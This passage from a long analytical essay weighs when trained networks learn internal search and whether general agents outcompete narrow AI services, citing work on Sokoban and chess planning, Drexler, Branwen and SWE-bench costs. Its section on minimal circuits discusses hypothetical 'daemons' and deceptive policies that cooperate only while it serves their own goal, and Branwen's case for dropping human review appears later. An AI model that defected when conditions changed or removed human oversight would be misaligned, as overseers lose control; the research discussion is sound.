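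The model also assumes that f(x) doesn't depend on N, because a search algorithm looks much the same wherever it is used. That is reasonable for a thousand mazes. But search also requires predicting what each action leads to, and a network that can do this in a maze can't necessarily do it in chess. If each new kind of situation increases f(x), diversity favors search less than the model implies.

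The model doesn't penalize running the search, although it limits how much computing the network has. If the training process instead penalizes running time, so that each unit of search is worth half as much, the threshold in the example doubles from 11 situations to 22.

The formula also does not account for whether training can reach the best x. Most training methods improve a network in small steps, and a partly formed search algorithm may work no better than none. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect networks to learn search only where performance can improve almost steadily along the way. They think large networks and networks that can store intermediate results are more likely to learn it.

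*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) directly measured the trade-off between training and search. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. The networks used a hand-written tree search. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation could reduce the computation needed during play by a factor of about 15, until the search had shrunk to a single position. Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less computation than improving it through training. He explained the result with the idea behind the toy model, that a search during play has to deal with only one case, while training has to cover all of them.

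At his exchange rate, training ten times as much adds nine times the original training compute and saves 14/15 of the search compute. This reduces total compute only if the program would otherwise use more than about 9.6 times its original training compute on search over its lifetime. Because programmers supplied the search procedure, the experiment can't show whether training would have produced one.

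### What varied training data does

More recent experiments vary the number of training tasks, which is close to varying N. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models. In one experiment, the network received a sequence of balls drawn from one of several urns and had to predict the next ball. It could memorize the training urns and identify which one the sequence came from, or it could count the balls of each type so far, which also works for urns not in its training set.

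The networks memorized the urns when training included only a few, and learned the general method when it included many. With intermediate numbers, they often learned the general method first and then switched to memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off: memorizing fits the training data better, but it is the more complex solution when there are many urns, so the network takes longer to adopt it.

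The toy model supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. With 12 situations, raising P from 100 to 1,000 leaves search power at 6, and all the extra effort goes into habits. Search's share of the total falls from 68% to 7%.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies two thresholds. As the data becomes more varied, memorizing becomes slower while the general method forms at about the same speed, so above the first threshold the general method forms first. The second threshold probably exists because the network can store and retrieve only a limited number of tasks. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), test error rose during training with 10 tasks but fell steadily with 100.

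These results support the claim that variety favors general methods. They are weaker evidence about search, because counting balls is a general method that involves no search for actions.

### One maze, two kinds of cost

Training can favor a general search procedure even when the training tasks aren't varied. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a network that receives a map of a maze and must output a path through it, when training contains only one maze. A program that stores the route must record every turn, while a general path-finder works out the turns from the map when it runs. If the maze is long and complicated enough, the path-finder is the shorter program. A training process that strongly favors short programs might then produce a network that can solve every maze, even though it was trained on only one.

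Suppose the route has 10,000 turns, each a choice between two directions with no pattern to it. Storing it takes 10,000 bits, while a compact path-finder might take 2,400. But following the stored route takes about 10,000 steps of computing, while the path-finder may need a million because it explores dead ends. To score programs on both length and computing, one can add a penalty for each step to the program's length in bits. The path-finder then scores better only if the penalty is less than about 1/130 of a bit per step.

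Hubinger and colleagues concluded that penalizing a program's length makes learned search more likely, while penalizing its running time makes it less likely. Under a time penalty, more of the computation happens during training, which leaves the network with heuristics it can apply directly.

Researchers disagree about which penalty better describes real training. Ivan Vendrov argued in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that ordinary deep learning searches for programs that use a fixed amount of computing, and doesn't strongly favor short ones. Under those conditions, an inner search is a poor use of the network's computing and memory. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had written in *Open question* (2018) that almost all realistic learning methods strongly favor simplicity. His example was weight sharing, in which a network uses the same numbers in many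 places. Both can be partly right, because weight sharing makes a network reuse one procedure across a whole board but doesn't make the network as short as possible.

### Can the smallest circuit contain a goal-directed process?

In his post, Christiano considered the extreme case, in which training selects only for efficient computation. A boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates without loops, and its size is the number of gates. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", meaning a process that pursues its own goal and solves the problem only because doing so serves that goal. Such a process might stop cooperating when conditions changed.

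Christiano suspected that the answer was no. A daemon has to work out whether predicting well is in its interest, and a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and assume the answer is yes. This is hard to prove, partly because nobody has a precise definition of a daemon. The daemon's reasoning could also be so scrambled with the useful computation that no efficient procedure could separate them, which rules out most of the obvious ways to construct the smaller circuit. Christiano didn't think the question had much direct importance, given how strongly real training favors simplicity, but he expected work on it to produce useful concepts.

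Evan Hubinger replied in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) with a conditional result. Suppose that the fastest solution for some set of tasks is to run a learning algorithm that finds a policy and then follow that policy, and that on at least one of these tasks the algorithm finds a policy that behaves deceptively. Hubinger combines the tasks into one large task, which begins by picking one of them at random. The smallest circuit for the large task is then the same as the smallest circuit for the set, and it behaves deceptively whenever the task with the deceptive policy is picked. Even if selecting for efficiency makes the outer circuit safe, that circuit need not select its own policies for efficiency.

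The first condition also depends on circuit size. When there are only a few tasks, the smallest circuit will probably be a lookup table, which is a list of answers. Each new task makes the table longer, while the learning algorithm stays the same size. Suppose the table needs 50 gates per task and the learning algorithm needs a million gates in total. With these invented figures, the learning algorithm is smaller once there are more than 20,000 tasks.

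Readers doubted that the fastest solution would ever learn a policy when the best policy could be built in from the start. People use machine learning to recognize images because they don't know how to write the program directly, but a directly written program would be faster. Hubinger answered with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. There are so many such functions that a table of answers would be huge, and he would be surprised if anything beat an algorithm that follows the slope downhill. One reader conceded that a plain table would lose, but still expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics.

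Another commenter noticed that the proof never uses the claim about searching or any property of deception. It shows that asking whether a smallest circuit can be deceptive for a set of tasks is equivalent to asking whether one can be deceptive for a single task, and both questions are open. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than his use of it, and said he included the part about learning algorithms to make the assumptions plausible. Christiano's question therefore remains open. Even a proof that some smallest circuits search would not show that they contain daemons, because an algorithm can search for a function's lowest point by moving downhill without having any goal beyond that function.

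### What researchers have found inside networks

Hubinger and colleagues didn't expect to find mesa-optimizers in the systems of 2019, because training used far more computing than running a model, which favored habits over search. Two changes since then favor search. Developers now train language models on text about almost every subject, which makes N very large. People wrote much of that text, and Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a system that learns to predict people, who often plan, might reuse the same machinery to make its own plans. Developers have also built reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and can spend more computing on harder questions. The written steps act as a memory for intermediate results, one of the features that Hubinger and colleagues expected to make search easier to learn.

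The most detailed example of learned search comes from a much smaller network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned from rewards alone, without being given a planning algorithm. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how it plans. Part of the network's memory works like a map of the level, marking the direction in which a box will leave each square. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can take over. If two complete paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

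Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 memory channels that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level after the researchers strengthened the connections that extend paths. They found the same mechanisms in four more networks that they trained separately. They call the network a mesa-optimizer. It arose under the conditions that the 2019 paper named, since it trained on many different levels and could store its intermediate results.

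Chess is a test of the guess that a strong network without a tree search would have to learn to look ahead. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, normally combines its network with a hand-written tree search. Without the search, the network still reached ratings of about 2,100 to 2,300 on the chess site Lichess. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found that the network represents future moves internally and uses them to choose its next move. The guess was largely right, although Leela's network had the advantage of learning by imitating the results of a tree search.

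Looking ahead doesn't always decide the move, however. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) tracks which move Leela's network favored at each stage of its calculation. In 8,648 chess puzzles, the network favored the winning move at an intermediate stage and then switched to another. The winning moves were mostly sacrifices, and the replacements were usually quiet, safe moves. When the researchers weakened the network's preference for safety, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The toy model adds the contributions of search and habits, but in these positions the habits cancel what the search has found.

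*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) points out that the planning in both games covers a single task and a limited number of moves. Evidence from language models is weaker. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as doing hidden planning only if an internal representation causes it to produce a later word and also shapes the words leading up to it. For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of the five Qwen-3 models they analyzed, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably, though smaller ones had the beginnings of the same mechanism.

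Even the large Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead when writing rhyming couplets. Earlier research had found longer planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a representation of "rabbit" shaped the line that ended in that word. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for similar planning in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest models of each family, they could read information about the coming rhyme at the end of the first line. Only Gemma-3-27B used the information stored there. When the researchers swapped it for information about a different rhyme, up to 63% of the lines generated followed the new rhyme. The swap had almost no effect in the other models, because they kept referring back to the word they had to rhyme with.

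Language models seem to rely on written reasoning to solve multi-step problems. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained a model to decide whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list, then tried to predict its answer from its internal state as it counted. Their predictions were no better than chance until the last digit and more than 90% accurate after it, so the model did not have the answer before it finished counting. If this holds generally, most of a language model's ability to search depends on the text it generates, and users pay for that text on every run. Sandmann and colleagues similarly describe reasoning models as searching among possible chains of reasoning. Further training on the successful chains then teaches the model to produce directly some of what it previously had to search for.

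Theoretical and experimental results differ on how readily transformers learn a proper search. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a small transformer can learn from rewards to explore a branching tree, backing out of dead ends until it finds the goal. But in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026), transformers trained on records of such searches learned shortcuts, relying on patterns in the search history when they should have checked the current state of the problem.

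### Search without goals in the world

A network can search for paths without being an agent with goals in the world. The Sokoban network chooses its own steps on levels it has never seen, but it can only represent plans made of moves on a grid. In the toy model, such a network handles a large number of situations, N, within one kind of task. A general agent must also work across many kinds of task, a number written as K in the break-even rule. Training on a million mazes raises N but not K, so it gives little reason to expect a system that can book a flight.

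A learned search can still optimize for something its developers didn't intend, just as the AI in Salib's example learned to collect keys it didn't need. The Sokoban network has a harmless mismatch like this. Training penalized it slightly for every step, but the values it assigns to paths don't depend on their length. It usually takes the shorter path only because that path connects to the target first.

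Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a system that searches will also have coherent goals, though they noted that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for such goals. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimize for a goal.

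## Translation and engineering design: many narrow services or one general agent

Two writers have made opposite forecasts about which AI systems companies will build and customers will buy. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected people to get what they want from AI through a growing collection of task-focused services, which would leave little reason to build a general agent. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that customers would prefer agents almost everywhere and that agents would also be more intelligent.

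### Drexler's services

Drexler calls his model "comprehensive AI services". Together, the services can do anything a general agent could, and one of them is developing new services. When a customer needs something that nobody offers yet, AI-assisted developers design, train and test a system for it. Some services can be agents, as long as their tasks are stable and bounded. Drexler's doubts concern a single self-modifying agent that has every ability and may pursue open-ended goals, which is much more ambitious than an ordinary general agent.

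Translation is his simplest example. The system receives a text, returns a translation, and is finished. Broad knowledge makes it better at this, since translating a chemistry textbook takes some chemistry and a novel some psychology, but it doesn't give the system any other task. Training for efficiency as well as quality will remove computation that doesn't improve the translation. Developers never have to write a definition of translation, because the training examples and scoring convey it.

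Google had already trained one network to translate in both directions between 12 pairs of languages. Drexler notes that it had 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), no more than the network for a single pair, and translated almost as well as the best single-pair systems. Twelve separate networks of that size would have had about 3.3 billion parameters in total.

Engineering design looks more dangerous. A useful design system has to discuss what people want, model the physical world and make plans, and Drexler acknowledges that this fits the classic description of an AI system that could become a dangerous agent. He proposes dividing the work among several components. One talks with the client and turns remarks and sketches into an informal concept, and another converts the concept into technical specifications. The core proposes candidate designs, simulates them and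 scores them against the specifications, while a library keeps earlier results for reuse. No component is tasked with improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. Drexler expects real systems to be divided further, because computer chips and aircraft structures require quite different design methods. The client stays involved throughout, since finding out what the client wants is part of the job.

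### Why he expected little demand for general agents

Customers pay for a translated contract or a working pump, and no such service needs every ability an AI could have. Drexler concludes that economic and military competition creates demand for services but only a weak incentive to build a self-modifying general agent. He argues that such an agent would be harder to make and riskier to use. He expects curiosity and long-standing ambition to attract some researchers to building one anyway.

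He also disputes that a single agent is the simpler design. An agent that can translate, design pumps and improve itself must contain whatever machinery those tasks require, plus some way to coordinate it. Combining everything in one system hides the complexity without reducing it. Setting the agent's goals also becomes harder, because they have to motivate all the useful tasks and nothing else. In terms of the break-even rule, this amounts to claiming that the agent's fixed cost, G, is at least K × D, the cost of all the direct solutions it would replace. If so, the agent can't cost less than those solutions, however many kinds of task it takes on, unless it is also cheaper to run.

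Drexler also argues that agents cost less to train when they pool their experience, as Tesla's cars do, than when each learns separately. With N agents in the pool, collecting a given amount of experience takes 1/N of the time, and the training cost per agent is 1/N of the total. A $100 million training run costs $100,000 per agent when 1,000 agents share it, and $100 when a million do. Pooling also spreads the work of human help. If a person has to explain what to do in each new situation, the burden may be intolerable for the owner of a single agent but hardly noticeable when a million owners share it.

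Drexler applies this arithmetic to agents that do similar tasks. It also applies to one model that does many different tasks, and there it favors generality. Suppose, with invented figures, that a separate system for each service costs $10 million, while a general model costs $300 million to train and $1 million to adapt to each service. The general model is then cheaper from 34 services upward. If it also costs a tenth of a cent more per use, and customers use each service a billion times, the threshold rises to 38 services. At nine billion uses per service, the general model is never cheaper, however many services it covers. Translation, with its enormous volume, is therefore a good candidate for a narrow system even if general models exist.

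Drexler concedes that a world full of AI services would make general agents easier to build. Systems that can develop any AI service can presumably develop a general agent too, and he thinks somebody probably would "unless actively prevented". He sees no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. Existing services would lower the fixed cost of building an agent, because its builder could reuse their components, but they would also reduce the savings from using it, because most jobs would already have a direct solution. Drexler's forecast holds only if the second effect is larger.

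### Branwen's case for agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* begins by arguing that customers want results. People who ask Google Maps for a route want to reach their destination, and many would rather not drive at all. A trader wants profits more than excellent stock advice. Branwen therefore expects agents that deliver the result to displace tools that leave the last step to a person, unless the agents are considerably worse.

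The human step also limits speed. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, eliminating a step that takes a share f of the total time makes the whole process 1/(1 − f) times as fast. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, so improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions. The law also implies that the human step matters more as the software gets better. Suppose an engineering design takes nine hours of software time and one hour of review by an engineer.

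| Speed of the software | Time with review | Time without review | Gain from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 hours | 9 hours | 1.1 times as fast |
| 10 times as fast | 1.9 hours | 0.9 hours | 2.1 times as fast |
| 100 times as fast | 1.09 hours | 0.09 hours | 12.1 times as fast |

Whether the gain is worth having depends on the rest of the project. If a bridge takes two years to build, an hour of design review won't noticeably delay its opening, and a missed error could be very expensive. Drexler similarly expects people to hand over decisions in financial trading and missile defense, where speed is critical, but to keep control of long-term strategy, where they have time to choose among the options an AI suggests.

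Branwen doubts that human reviewers will keep improving the quality of the work. Branwen's example is advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and these could be as trivial as a wrong click. Chess is a favorable case for this argument, though, because the rules determine who has won. Whether a building design is good depends partly on what the client wants, so the client can contribute even when the software is better at engineering.

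Branwen's more unusual claim is that acting makes a system better at thinking. A network can learn more efficiently if it chooses which examples to study, how long to work on each problem and which outside resources to consult. Suppose a program must find the point on a scale where one category ends and another begins, to within a thousandth of the scale's length. It needs roughly a thousand examples if they are chosen at random, but only ten if it always asks about the middle of the remaining gap. Branwen cites theoretical results of this kind, as well as the Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that human players had never reached.

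These examples support giving a system some control over its own learning. They give weaker support for building a general agent, because AlphaGo chose its moves and practice games within a single task. Like the learned search in mazes and Sokoban, it handled many situations of one kind. A translation service could also choose its own training texts and still only translate.

### Can an agent always match a tool?

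*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also contains what Branwen calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always match a tool by giving its answer without acting, and it can do better when actions help.

Branwen adds the conditions that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the effort. For example, a translation agent that can email the author with questions has to learn which questions are worth the delay. Until it does, it may be slower than a plain translator and no more accurate.

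The proviso about the horizon matters more for bounded tasks. Suppose an agent can spend $50 testing an alternative method that has a 50% chance of saving $4 on every later job. The expected saving is $2 per job, so the test pays for itself only if more than 25 jobs follow. With a single job, a sensible agent would skip the test and perform no better than the tool.

Even if both provisos hold, the proof compares performance and leaves out cost. An agent that behaves like a tool still costs as much as any other agent. Branwen admits that agents are harder to implement and can need much more computing to train, but expects their advantage to grow as hardware improves and as tasks become harder and more valuable. Elsewhere in the essay, Branwen says that agents can get better results with less computation. The two statements are compatible if an agent uses more computing in training and less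 on each answer, but then it must produce many answers before it uses less computing overall. So Branwen's argument gives a company reason to invest in an agent for a large, continuing problem, but very little reason to build one for a single request.

### What language models changed

Both writers worked out their main arguments before large language models became commercial products. The computer scientist Boaz Barak later replied to Branwen with those models in mind. Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them. But he thinks it is hard to find a more efficient way to turn computing into intelligence than training a network to predict a fixed body of data, during which the network takes no actions. He compares the trained predictor inside GPT-3.5 to a forklift, with a light adapter on top that turns it into a useful chatbot. By his account, the predictor took 99.9%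 of the computing. On a training budget of $100 million, that leaves $100,000 for the adapter.

The adapter's share has probably grown since then, because developers train reasoning models much more heavily with rewards. If Barak is even roughly right, a system's intelligence comes mainly from prediction, whereas Branwen's argument would suggest that it comes mainly from acting. But Barak's account also makes agents cheaper, because a developer who already has a predictor can turn it into an agent for a small fraction of what the predictor cost. Prediction may even supply some of the agency. Branwen had treated the danger of planning inside a tool as mostly theoretical until GPT-3, trained only to predict text, turned out to imitate agents well.

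Drexler revisited his forecast after GPT-4 appeared. He had expected specialized services to run on specialized systems, but found that one model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this undercut his argument about complexity "significantly (but not decisively)", and that general agents might be easier to reach than he had thought. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be worth more than a structure of task-focused ones. He also noticed that a general model is easy to specialize, through further training or just instructions. In the invented example above, adapting a general model costs $1 million, compared with $10 million for making a separate system.

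### A Tool World and an Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, simulates two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045 to estimate how much faster an economy would grow with autonomous AI than with AI that only assists people.

In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive but never replaces a worker, and the size of the population limits how much work gets done. In Agent World, AI systems are perfect substitutes for human workers, and each agent does the work of between one and ten people. The number of agents depends on the economy's stock of computing hardware, which becomes 15% cheaper every year until its price reaches a floor. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, falling hardware prices can also make the number of agents grow faster than the hardware. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations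 with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| Economy | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's output in 2045 is 3.55 times Tool World's, but a minority of runaway simulations raises this average a great deal. At the median growth rates, Agent World's output is only about 1.65 times as large. In about 2% of the simulations, Tool World grows slightly faster because the agents are inefficient and computing is scarce.

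Sytsma acknowledges that much of the gap follows from the definitions, since the human population limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World. The result depends most on how many agents a unit of hardware can support, which the simulations vary by a factor of 1,000. Sytsma also assumes that the agents are safe and that displaced workers cause no disruption. Even under these assumptions, which favor Agent World, Tool World would be the better choice if its greater safety and other benefits were worth more than about 1.2 to 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output, depending on the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

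Sytsma's simulations don't settle the dispute between Drexler and Branwen, because they don't compare one general agent with a set of narrow systems that do the same jobs. Drexler's services could replace workers too, since he expected AI to automate human tasks bit by bit, perhaps thoroughly. A translation service that needs no human translator replaces workers without pursuing goals of its own, but Sytsma allows such replacement only in Agent World. The difference of 3.8 percentage points in average growth is therefore an estimate of what an economy gains by taking people out of the work. This is Branwen's point about slow human steps, applied on a much larger scale.

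### What customers were buying in 2026

Anthropic sells one family of models, Claude, for many kinds of task, so the customers for all of them share the cost of training. The company offers Claude through an interface for other companies' software, as the coding agent Claude Code, and as an assistant for office work. When it announced a $30 billion funding round, Anthropic said that businesses that start with one of these uses go on to expand their use of Claude. In October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public, it disclosed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, about 14 times as much as a year earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*).

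The accounts also show a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the company had to revalue notes it had issued because its share price rose, and that cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion, so the loss doesn't mean that customers failed to cover the costs. Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so it is counting on spreading that cost over many more uses.

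An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the biggest cause of Anthropic's growth and says customers are using more agents to complete more steps. In February, sales of Claude Code were running at more than $2.5 billion a year, about 18% of the $14 billion total that Anthropic reported around that time.

Running the agents is also getting cheaper. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, a task costs 40% less with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. In the break-even example, a cut of that size would raise the limit for an existing agent from about 2,525 repetitions to about 4,240.

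Spending is uneven. Rijo counts 11,900 customers that spend more than $100,000, while business users who don't write code average less than $75 a month. The low average could mean that office workers mostly ask for advice and do the work themselves, as Drexler's model would allow, or that delegation is cheap. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports a cost of $0.13 to $0.48 per successful business task, so $75 would pay for about 150 to 580 tasks.

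Drexler's forecast of how costs would be spread has held up better than his forecast of what developers would build. As he predicted, developers train centrally and divide the expense among a huge number of users. But he expected a separate system behind each service, and one model now supplies many services. His doubts about the incentives to build general agents also look weaker. Customers pay for agents that carry out whole assignments, and Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI. Drexler also expected AI to speed up AI research, but through many specialized tools rather than a central general agent.

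Branwen was right that customers would pay for results, and the human step is becoming the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts. Franzen reports that Anthropic wants to move toward millions of autonomous collaborators working on assignments that last weeks. He also reports that the company warns investors that human reviewers may not be able to keep up, and says it is unclear when an agent's actions could legally bind the organization using it. Branwen had listed legal regulation and fear of rare disasters among the things that might slow adoption of agents.

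Anthropic is only one company, and its most successful agent writes software, where tests can often show quickly whether the work succeeded. Its sales are weak evidence about engineering design, where a fault may take years to appear. They do suggest that customers who wanted software have already helped pay for a model that can also translate a contract, which neither forecast described.

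## Fixing software bugs: a fixed procedure against an agent

Fixing a software bug is a bounded task, but nobody knows at the start which steps it will take. In 2024, a procedure with a fixed order of steps fixed more bugs on a standard test than any open-source agent, and it cost less than most of them. It did so even though agents seem well suited to the task, since they can choose each step based on the result of the last. By mid-2025, agents were fixing more bugs than the procedure, although with some models the procedure still cost less per fix.

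### A bug report and hidden tests

The standard test is SWE-bench. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (Xiang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how SWE-bench's makers chose its tasks. They collected code changes that the maintainers of 12 popular Python projects had accepted, then kept those that resolved a reported problem (an issue), altered the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

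An AI system taking the test gets the text of the issue and the whole code repository as it stood before the human fix. It must return a patch (a set of edits to the code) that passes tests the system can't see while it works.

Researchers often use a subset of SWE-bench. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks, mainly bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified has 500, which human reviewers checked for clear descriptions and suitable tests. The human-written fixes in Verified average 14 lines.

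A patch that passes the tests doesn't always show that the agent worked out a correct fix. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) cites a manual check of the passing patches from SWE-agent, an early agent, running on GPT-4. For 32.7% of them, the issue or its comments already contained the solution, and for 31.1% the tests were too weak to show that the patch worked. Excluding these cases lowered the agent's success rate from 12.5% to 4.0%.

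### Agentless, phase by phase

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether fixing bugs required an agent. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns on one issue, and a mistake in an early turn could spoil all the later ones. Their alternative, Agentless, is a workflow in which ordinary code sets the order of the steps and a language model does the work within each step, without deciding what to do next.

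The procedure begins by locating the fault. The model reads the issue and a tree of the project's folder and file names, then lists suspicious files. A separate search adds files whose code resembles the text of the issue. Agentless keeps the top three files and shows the model only the headings of their classes and functions. The model picks the relevant ones, reads their full code and marks the places to edit. Agentless repeats this last step four times because the model's answers vary.

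This narrows the search from about 3,400 lines of code to an average of about 180 in each set of guesses, but it also excludes some of the faults. The chosen files include the right ones for 82% of the tasks, while each final set of guesses covers the right places for only about half.

In the repair phase, the model writes ten candidate patches for each of the four sets, 40 in all. It writes each one as a short search-and-replace edit, which is cheaper and less error-prone than rewriting the surrounding code.

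Agentless then picks one of the 40 patches. The model writes test programs meant to reproduce the bug. Agentless runs them on the original code, discards any that don't show the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest. It also runs the project's existing tests on every patch and keeps the patches that break the fewest. It narrows these to the patches that pass the new test, or keeps them all if none do. Finally, it submits the most common remaining patch, ignoring differences in spacing and comments.

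The validation phase greatly increased the number of tasks fixed. Choosing the most common patch fixed 77 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. Adding the existing tests raised this to 81, and adding the model's own tests raised it to 96. A perfect choice among the 40 patches would have fixed 126. However, the model's tests were often unreliable. Agentless found a test that seemed to reproduce the bug for 213 tasks, but only 94 of those tests gave the right answer when run on the human fix.

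### What a fix cost in 2024

The first version of Agentless, from July 2024, fixed 27.33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite at an average cost of $0.34 per task. The version described above, from October, fixed 32.00% at $0.70. It fixed 14 more of the 300 tasks, at an extra cost of about $7.70 per additional fix. Of the $0.70, about $0.15 was spent on locating the fault, $0.29 on writing patches and $0.25 on testing them.

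Xia and colleagues compared Agentless with 26 agents, only seven of which had published costs. The table lists six of the seven. The last column is the cost per issue divided by the success rate.

| System | Model | Issues fixed | Cost per issue | Cost per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless, October | GPT-4o | 32.00% | $0.70 | $2.19 |
| CodeR | GPT-4 | 28.33% | $3.34 | $11.79 |
| SIMA | GPT-4o | 27.67% | $0.82 | $2.96 |
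| Agentless, July | GPT-4o | 27.33% | $0.34 | $1.24 |
| OpenDevin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.67% | $1.14 | $4.28 |
| Moatless | GPT-4o | 24.67% | $0.14 | $0.57 |
| AutoCodeRover | GPT-4 | 19.00% | $0.45 | $2.37 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 18.33% | $2.53 | $13.80 |

The seventh, SpecRover, came very close to Agentless, fixing 31.00% of issues at a cost of $0.65. Eight closed-source systems fixed more issues than Agentless, up to 43%, but their developers had not published their costs.

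With the same model, the fixed procedure Agentless resolved far more issues than the agent SWE-agent for about a quarter of the price. But Moatless, which is also an agent, cost about a quarter as much per fix as Agentless, so letting a model choose its own steps doesn't have to be expensive. Agentless costs more than Moatless because it generates 40 patches and additional tests.

The ranking changes again when the cost of reviewing patches is included. Outside a benchmark there are no hidden tests, so a programmer must review every patch, including the bad ones. If each review costs more than about $1.74, Agentless is cheaper per fix than Moatless, because fewer of its patches are wrong. At $40 an hour, $1.74 buys less than three minutes of a programmer's time.

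Xia and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the issue revealed about the fault's location. Agentless did about as well as the closed-source agents when the issue named the location or contained a useful keyword, but worse when it gave no clue. An agent's freedom to search should be worth paying for in those cases, and the advantage was already visible in 2024.

### When agents moved ahead

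On SWE-bench Verified, Agentless with GPT-4o fixed 38.8% of the issues in 2024, while Anthropic's own agent fixed 49.0% with a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of that gap came from the model, since Agentless reached 50.8% with the newer Claude. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) compares this version of Agentless and Anthropic's agent with OpenHands, the successor to OpenDevin, which fixed 53.0%. The three systems often fixed different issues, and together they fixed 335 of the 500 (67%), including 30 that only Agentless fixed. To benefit from all three, a user would need a reliable way to tell which patch was right.

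Agents moved clearly ahead of fixed procedures in the first half of 2025. The model card on Replicate's *Kimi K2 Instruct* page gives SWE-bench Verified scores for the same models used with a fixed procedure and as agents.

| Model | Agentless, one patch and no tests | Agent, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 53.0% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.2% | 72.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 65.8% |
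| Qwen3 | 39.4% | 34.4% |

The comparison is unfair to Agentless because it leaves out the 40 patches and the validation phase. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its model fixed 48.0% of the issues when it wrote one patch and one test, and 60.4% when it wrote 40 of each. If the other models gained the same 12.4 points, Kimi K2 would do almost equally well with Agentless and as an agent, but Claude Sonnet 4 would still do about ten points better as an agent. The table marks the Claude agent scores with an asterisk, and they may come from a somewhat different setup.

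Qwen3 did worse as an agent than with the fixed procedure, so the freedom to choose steps helps only a model that can use it well. Developers had begun training models for this, but Yang and colleagues explain that it is difficult because an agent's run may last tens or hundreds of steps, with a reward only at the end if the final patch passes. This makes it hard to tell which steps deserved credit, and training often becomes unstable. With a fixed procedure, developers can train each step separately and check its result.

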